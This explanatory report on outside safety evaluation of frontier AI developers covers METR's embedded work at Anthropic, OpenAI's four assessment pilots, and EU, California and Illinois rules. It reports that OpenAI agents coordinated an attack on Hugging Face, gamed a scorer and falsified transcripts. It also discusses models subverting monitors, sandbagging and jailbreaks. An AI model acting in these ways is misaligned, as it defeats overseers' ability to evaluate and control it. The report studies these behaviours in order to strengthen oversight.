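By these standards, METR's position at Anthropic is good on access and duration and weaker on disclosure. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, though METR said the redactions mattered, as the paper recommends.

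Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although METR received more than it had expected. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. GovAI's proposal would require a developer that refuses to share information to give the evaluator a specific reason.

The early assessments were also small. Charnock and colleagues note that the March pilot was brief and examined only a narrow range of activity. It showed that an outsider could do useful work inside a frontier developer, but it is much weaker evidence that a permanent team could keep up with everything the company does. OpenAI has since promised employee-like access too, although Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its first agreements fall short.

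### Can METR be independent?

In September 2026 the critic SE Gyges objected that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small for the task and removable at will. METR's later work provides evidence on all three points.

METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

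During the November assessment, one team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic. They received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed all this. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods mainly to protect trade secrets, but one that covered jobs at the company under assessment would also have prevented this conflict.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not depend on fees from developers. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of this standard, but the operational part is harder to meet because an organisation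 that studies unreleased models depends on developers for access to them.

METR has nevertheless been willing to publish criticism of Anthropic. In both May and October it said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it told the public how much the company had redacted. But outsiders can't check how often METR softened a criticism.

The objection about size is correct for the November assessment, because the equivalent of two and a half people can't examine a whole frontier developer. Six people can do more, and METR has money to hire. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Charnock and colleagues similarly expect that several organisations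 will sometimes have to combine their skills.

A small evaluator also has to protect the secrets it learns. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But a developer worried about leaks can cite such incidents as a reason to limit access, and an evaluator with few staff may struggle to meet the security standards of a company many times its size.

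The hardest criticism to answer is that Anthropic can remove METR at will, and more staff and money would not change that. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A commenter on its summary of the Frontier Risk Report put the point more bluntly: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

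Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly committed the company to embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, which represents evaluators, has set out minimum conditions for such work. Because the arrangement is public, Anthropic could not end it as quietly as a company could have left the Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic could more easily narrow METR's access one request at a time. METR was able to tell readers about the cancelled check on computing power, and a contract could guarantee its right to report any such cancellation, along with any reason the company gave.

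## Four evaluators inside OpenAI

METR worked on OpenAI's premises before its team moved into Anthropic's offices. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. That investigation took six days. In November OpenAI announced longer assessments by four outside organisations, on terms that critics consider much weaker than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

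### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood arrived on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, expecting to stay for two days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they raised questions in their first report to OpenAI about how the company had put together its datasets. OpenAI invited them back in early August to clarify this and run more experiments. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

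The evaluators ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, 400 times the largest grant in OpenAI's programme for outside researchers. Few independent researchers could have afforded to analyse so much material, even if OpenAI had published it.

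The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, more than trying to steal the answers.

The investigators corrected at least one error on their return visits. They had first thought that a name appearing often in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. A report written after two days could have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

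The investigators could not query the unreleased model that took part alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. They could read its reasoning, but could not restart it from a chosen point with different evidence to see whether it would still take part. Anthropic had run such tests on its own incidents, and the results changed its view of why its models had continued. Because METR and Redwood could not run them, their account of the unreleased model's motives depends on what the model wrote.

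The transcripts were also imperfect evidence. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, and some communication was missing from the data. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators could not explain why a large share of the agents they were studying stopped at the same point early on 12 July.

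They studied only agents that had taken part in the exchange of messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so these were at most a few per cent of the total. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 doesn't show how often the models would join an attack in general, because most agents may never have seen the others' messages.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could describe what the agents did, but not how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's changes would stop it. METR has since called for root-cause investigations with deeper access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For the most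 thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions that the report mentions. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

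The investigation is good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it does not confirm OpenAI's account of the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

### The four agreements

The next assessments are longer and cover more of the development process. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave.

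| | Main question | People and time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training? | Interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | Model internals, which they analyse with Goodfire's own platform |
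| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | A first assessment of one training run, with a second on monitoring planned | Checkpoints that METR can query, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A few models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

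In its first assessment, METR can query the relevant checkpoints and look at behaviour during training, which addresses two of the main limits on its work in August. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR also sets its own priorities within the agreed run and resources, and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. But it has this access to only one training run, so its findings may not apply to models that OpenAI trained differently.

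Transluce will mainly review tests that OpenAI has already designed, though it can also use some of its own tools on the available models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and that OpenAI will decide each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

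Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is closer to supplementation than to an independent check. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may still be valuable, since white-box research on the strongest closed models is rare outside the companies that build them. Goodfire says it will publish what it learns, but that would not make its work an audit.

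### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research designed its assessment around claims that it thinks a developer must be able to defend. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This gives evaluators a clearer task than a general search for problems. It also makes gaps easier to see, because evaluators can name any claim they lacked the evidence to assess.

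Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the idea to subversion, which it defines as a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. For example, a model might disable a monitor or tamper with the training of the next model. The developer must be able to make four claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
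|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks in which the model scored better by undermining a safeguard |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A realistic test in which the model tries it |
| Models have not attempted it in internal use | One genuine attempt in the company's records |
| People or monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Subversive reasoning that the monitors miss |

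The first claim is already open to doubt. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly put a grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Such a model is not necessarily trying to subvert anyone, but it might if the grader rewarded subversion.

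The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose that models made three attempts at subversion inside the company, and that the monitors catch each attempt with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that the records show none of them is:

P(no attempt recorded) = (1 − d)³

If the monitors catch 90% of attempts, this chance is one in a thousand, and a clean record is strong evidence that there were not three attempts. If they catch only 30%, the chance is 34%, and a clean record is very weak evidence. The real chance could be higher, because a model that has found one way past a monitor may use it every time. Apollo's plan to assess internal use and detectability in the same report therefore makes sense.

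A narrow choice of material could also undermine the first claim. If OpenAI trained a model on 40 kinds of task, two of which rewarded subversion, and Apollo examined ten kinds at random, Apollo would have a 56% chance of missing both. OpenAI's selection could be better or worse than a random one, but Apollo could not tell which without knowing what else was available. A complete list of the training tasks, even without their contents, would help Apollo judge how much it had missed.

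For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results. It also offered records of changes made during training, access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, researchers to explain the material, and computing power for Apollo's own tests. This is enough to investigate all four claims to some extent, but nearly everything depends on what OpenAI selects or considers relevant.

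### What Apollo and Transluce can publish

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Both will set out Apollo's methods and conclusions, and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls these rights "meta-transparency".

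The published terms do not give OpenAI a general right to stop either Apollo's or Transluce's report, although some press coverage has described it as having a veto. Apollo's terms are better than those of the August investigation because they rule out redactions made only to hide bad news. In practice that rule may be hard to enforce, since an unfavourable finding often depends on confidential evidence that OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to remove.

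However, "veto" would be accurate for results about internal-only models. Transluce can examine at least one such model but cannot publish what it finds about any of them. If it found that an unreleased model showed the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face incident, it could not tell the public, at least while the model stayed internal. This seriously restricts an assessment inside a developer, because access to unreleased models is one of the main reasons for working inside one.

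Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Someone with authority over the company would therefore learn about a serious problem with an internal model, but the public could not see whether the committee had acted.

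OpenAI may also want time to fix problems before a report is published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's September principles for assessors include such a period. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw that attackers could use. It is harder to justify when the finding is that training rewards deception, because outsiders can't exploit that in the same way and it may be relevant to a decision about releasing the model.

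### What employees can tell evaluators

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, report it without relying on the engineer. Without access to those records, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for a statement. OpenAI might confirm the story, correct it or decline. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that this made its assessment of internal use less certain, but it could not tell them that an engineer had described a two-week gap.

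The rule has some advantages, since employees can be wrong or know only part of what happened, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. METR found OpenAI's written assertions useful for similar reasons when it tested GPT-5. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over information that exists only in people's memories, such as why a team dropped a test or ignored a warning.

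OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to freely. If someone not on the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That would help an evaluator who knows whom to ask for, but it is less useful to an employee who wants to report a problem his managers would prefer to keep quiet, because OpenAI would learn that he had contacted the evaluators.

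### The dismissal of three researchers

Employees already had a reason to be careful. On 1 October 2026, Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) identifies them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

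CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. According to Tech Times UK, OpenAI reached this conclusion after an internal investigation. The researchers later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to let evaluators work inside the company. NPR reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

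These accounts are not enough to decide whether the dismissals were fair. A company that lets outsiders see its secrets needs its staff to respect the agreed limits, and an employee who ignored them could make the company less willing to host evaluators. But a technical contact's job includes passing information to outsiders, and the limits may be unclear when an investigation changes from week to week. Korbak's role does not show that the dismissals concerned the Hugging Face investigation.

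Whatever the three did, the dismissals are likely to make their former colleagues more cautious with evaluators. An employee who isn't sure whether an agreement covers a fact will find it safer not to mention the fact. Apollo's approved list could reduce this problem for the people on it if OpenAI also tells them in writing what they can discuss. Employees not on the list would need a confidential way to raise concerns, for example with the board committee. Otherwise, evaluators will have to rely more on records, which may not show them what they have failed to ask about.

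### Altman's promise and the November terms

On 12 September, after Anthropic had said it would bring evaluators into the company, Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". The November agreements give assessors some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

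Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Messages between colleagues may show disagreements or repeated test failures, while official documents usually record only a team's conclusions. Von Arx also values interviews because employees can point out an evaluator's blind spots. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to retreat from.

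"Employee-like" access is an imprecise standard, because few employees of a large company can see everything. Charnock and colleagues measure it against the access of employees who do similar work. By that measure, Apollo's team would need the tools, messages and colleagues available to OpenAI's own alignment researchers, but not the company's financial records. The pilots fall short of this too, and they are temporary rather than continuous.

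OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI also says the pilots fulfill commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

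There is a reasonable case for starting with a limited pilot. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the organisations are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. A small team with broad access could also spend months learning how the company works without answering any question well. METR has one training run to examine and can decide how to examine it, so its assessment has a good chance of producing a useful result. Access can also grow. During the August investigation, OpenAI extended a two-day visit to six days and supplied more data when the investigators asked for it.

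Apollo's experience so far has been less encouraging. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, in Apollo's view, an embedded assessment with such a limited scope would not be credible. According to Alex Meinke, who heads research at Apollo, OpenAI took the work to cover only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

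If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could still find evidence that training encouraged subversion, because a single clear example would be enough. But it could not conclude that the model's training as a whole did not encourage subversion, and it would have little basis for judging internal use. Apollo was at least able to describe these limits publicly less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, which gives OpenAI time to widen the scope before the four months are over.

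## Rules and standards on access

OpenAI decided how much of its own training Apollo could examine, and most of the other arrangements also depended on a developer's consent. Laws in the European Union, California and Illinois now give developers some duties towards outside evaluators. Only the EU's rules cover in any detail what an evaluator should be able to see and do.

### When the EU requires outside evaluators

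The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but it does not require outsiders to do any of the testing.

That expectation comes from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, both its own staff and independent external evaluators must test it. This duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so an external test of hacking skills does not cover the other risks. Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks;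 and harmful manipulation.

The evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management, and the developer must not control their conclusions. They also need relevant expertise and good information security. An evaluator can accept a fee from the developer and still be independent, but one that earned most of its income from a single developer would have difficulty meeting this definition.

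The Code requires outside evaluators to "conduct" evaluations. Under that wording, METR's review of OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss would not count, but SecureBio's own tests of the fine-tuned model could. The Code does not specify how evaluators must access a model before release, so an API, a secure enclave or on-site access at the developer's office could all be acceptable. It does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is hard to do without live access. However, a developer could have its own staff do the open-ended testing and give the outside evaluators a fixed set of questions.

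A signatory does not need outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model the signatory has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the signatory must know of no change that would materially increase the risk. The signatory can disregard small gains in ability that do not materially add to the risk.

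This exception makes sense for minor updates, but small gains can add up. Suppose a developer releases ten models, each scoring two points higher on a hacking test than the last, and considers two points immaterial every time. If each model becomes the reference for the next, the tenth scores 20 points higher than the last model that outsiders tested. Signatories are asked to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which would give a regulator grounds to object. A limit on the total gain since the last outside test would be clearer.

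The second exception applies if the developer searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to delay the release until an evaluator becomes available. Some such exception is probably necessary because there are so few qualified organisations. But it could also reward a developer whose terms are so restrictive that nobody accepts them, so a regulator would need to see those terms.

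### What counts as adequate access

Developers must give outside evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and other resources:

- **Access** includes, "as appropriate", the model's activations, gradients, raw output scores and chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information** includes the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
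- **Time** must be enough to design or adapt a test, fix it, run it and analyse the results. The Code gives 20 business days or more as a suitable period for most risks and methods.
- **Other resources** include computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineering support to find bugs or refusals that lower a model's score.

The 20-day period is an example, so a developer can justify a shorter one for a simple test that the evaluator has run many times, while a new method may need longer. The Code also directs developers to consider the security risks of deeper access. People who could read an unreleased model's weights may first have to pass a background check.

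The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer can meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In their paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues match these three terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If that is right, a developer might seem free to choose the cheapest level.

According to the Code's introduction, however, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, AL2 would then be the usual minimum for a model that might be dangerous, and AL1 would be enough only when a simple test could conclusively rule out the risk. This reading is stricter than the table of levels alone suggests. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change over time.

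Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's express permission. An evaluator who runs hacking tests would still be wise to allow an automated monitor that raises an alarm if an agent escapes the test environment but does not store the test questions.

### Access after release

The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chains of thought if it produces them, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must also publish its criteria for assessing evaluators' applications.

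This is much more than researchers get from the credit programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic, which provide access only to the public API. Those programmes alone would not satisfy the Code. A developer could still meet it through separate agreements with a few evaluators, although the Code does not specify how many are enough.

Samwald and colleagues also include a form of safe harbour, under which a signatory may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

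Those terms would have helped some of the researchers whose accounts developers suspended. But the terms protect only evaluators a developer has accepted, so someone testing safeguards through an ordinary account would still risk a ban.

### The Code's legal force

The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show their compliance in some other way. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

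CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter's requirements may therefore influence how the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, judges companies that have not signed.

Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model before release. The report describes the access and resources that outside evaluators received, and whether their findings affected the decision to release the model. The developer can instead have the evaluators send the details of their access directly to the Office, which would let the evaluators tell the Office themselves if a test was rushed. The public gets only a summary, from which the developer can remove commercially sensitive information.

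### The AI Office's own power to test

Unlike outside evaluators, the Commission can demand access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act and evaluate it through the AI Office. It can do this when documents are not enough to establish whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

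An evaluator appointed by the Commission could test a model interactively without depending on the developer's goodwill. If the developer refused access, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand access and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The British and American institutes had no comparable power when they had disputes with developers or were given little time for testing.

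The AI Office also needs people who can use such access. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting supported a plan to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold. Otherwise, a small staff would have to spread its attention over many models no longer at the frontier.

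### Disclosure in California and audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures to reduce them. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

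SB 53 does not require developers to use outside evaluators. A company that gave no outside evaluators access could comply by saying so. That disclosure could still embarrass a company whose rivals do more, and journalists and customers can compare companies if they disclose how much access and time their evaluators had.

Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, also requires large frontier developers to describe their use of third parties in a published framework. Charnock and colleagues list it among the regulatory requirements for third-party work and quote a further duty to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance".

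A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what it promised, which an auditor can do without prompting the model. Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside team will test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge. The auditor can ask for the contract, the dates and the team's report, and interview the employee in charge. If the tests took place, the developer has kept its promise, even if each test lasted two days and the testers saw only filtered answers.

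Such an audit can still find things that a model test would miss. If a company promised to retest its safeguards after every change, an auditor with access to its records could discover that it had skipped a retest. But the audit is only as demanding as the rules and promises it checks, and a yearly audit requirement gives a developer some reason to promise less.

A legislature could reduce that temptation by setting a legal minimum, such as interactive access to each new model for an outside evaluator. The auditor would check whether the evaluator had received it. The EU has come closest, but its code is voluntary and leaves a good deal of room for interpretation.

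### AEF-1 and the evaluators' letter

Evaluators have also set out their own terms in AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Under the standard, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This wording usefully ties access to the question being studied. An evaluator counting refusals may need only an API, while one investigating whether a model recognises a test needs much more. But evaluators and developers can disagree about what is sufficient, and the standard has no regulator to decide.

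The Forum says that Transluce, METR and SecureBio have begun to adopt AEF-1, and gives METR's Frontier Risk Report as an example.

On 18 September 2026, after several chief executives had spoken in favour of embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks for five things:

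| Condition | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on the findings, and full editorial control |
| Variety | Several organisations with different expertise, free to say where they disagree |
| Transparency | Published methods, findings and terms of access, and direct contact with the company's board |
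| Protection | No retaliation for unflattering conclusions, and funding that would survive them |
| Access | The same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who assess similar risks, and private conversations with employees |

The letter goes further than the EU Code, which does not provide for offices or private conversations. It also goes further than OpenAI's November agreements, under which Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless other evidence supports it. Many signatories work for organisations that would carry out these assessments, including Transluce, AVERI and METR, though they signed as individuals. They stand to benefit from wider access, and they have worked without it themselves.

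The condition on transparency may be the hardest to apply. A company could remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time. Anthropic could try to defend its redactions from METR's November assessment as commercially sensitive under these terms too. The word "critical" would rule out trivial redactions, but someone independent would have to judge which ones were trivial.

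The AI Evaluator Forum wants conditions like these to become standardised and enforceable. It also says that embedded evaluations should not replace broader access for independent researchers, who would gain little from an arrangement open to only a few organisations.

### The White House Accord

Eleven days after the letter, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. Microsoft is not on the list, although its chief executive had expressed support for embedded evaluators.

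The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

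The one-page accord lets companies largely decide whom they invite and what they show them, so it would be hard to prove OpenAI wrong when it says that its narrow pilots fulfil the pledge. But the accord does make it awkward for Meta or xAI to host no outside evaluators. Basu notes that the accord also mentions possible future laws or regulations, so companies that want to avoid stricter rules have some reason to keep the promise.

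### A one-week test without the chain of thought

The rules are easier to compare if we apply them to one case. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is clearly more capable than its last one. It gives a qualified, independent nonprofit five business days of access through an API. The testers can see the model's answers and the system prompt, but not its chain of thought, and they cannot fine-tune it. They want to know whether a set of known jailbreaks gets past the filters on biological weapons, and whether the model deliberately underperforms on tests of its biological knowledge.

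| Rule | Known jailbreaks | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code before release: access | Probably met, because the answers show whether a jailbreak worked | Probably not met |
| EU Code before release: time | Arguable, if the testers already have the tool | Probably not met |
| EU Code after release, if access stayed the same | Not met, because evaluators must get any chain of thought and the least restricted version | Not met, for the same reasons |
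| AEF-1's requirement for sufficient technical access | Probably met | Probably not met |
| California's SB 53 | Met if the developer accurately reports the testers' involvement | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Depends on what the developer's framework promised | The same |

The Forum's letter does not apply, because these testers are not embedded in the company.

The two columns differ because of the Code's rules on elicitation. The Code requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. It also lists fine-tuning among the ways to bring out a model's full ability. Five days of reading answers would fall far short of this standard. The developer could not rely on its own, more thorough tests instead, because the outside evaluation is an additional requirement.

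Even for the jailbreaks, the test would be weak evidence that the safeguards work. Under the Code, developers are expected to assess their safeguards under attack, which takes more than replaying known jailbreaks. AISI's quick success against GPT-5.5 suggests that a skilled team could learn something useful in five days if it could invent its own attacks, but it would have little time to test the developer's fixes.

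Access to the chain of thought would help with the second question but might not settle it, since the sandbagging models' chains of thought in the UK institute's auditing game contained no plan to sandbag. To meet the Code on this question, the developer would probably have to give testers the chain of thought, some form of fine-tuning and about four weeks. It could run the fine-tuning itself on examples the testers supplied, as long as they could check how it did this and query the model afterwards.

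## Oversight, cost and interactivity compared

The EU's code leaves developers and evaluators free to choose among very different arrangements. This table compares one from each of the seven cases.

| Case | Who runs the test | Who can see the prompts | Can the tester adapt? | Depth of access | Outside people and time | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | OpenAI | OpenAI | Only by recommending changes | Documents and answers to questions | Two organisations and one researcher; changes had to fit into 14 business days | OpenAI offers payment; METR takes none | OpenAI had to approve METR's account |
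| Anthropic's hidden-objective game | Four teams of researchers | Not an issue in a staged exercise | Yes | Weights and training data for three teams, an API for the fourth | Four teams | Not stated | The researchers who ran it |
| METR's API tests of OpenAI models | METR | OpenAI, unless it agrees not to keep them | Yes | Outputs, and in later tests the chain of thought | Up to three weeks, where stated | METR's donors, with free tokens from developers | OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report |
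| Double-blind test of Gemini | An enclave | Only AVERI, if Google's unchecked code was harmless | Between runs, with new approval | Outputs | July and August 2026 | AVERI took no payment | Not stated; no score published |
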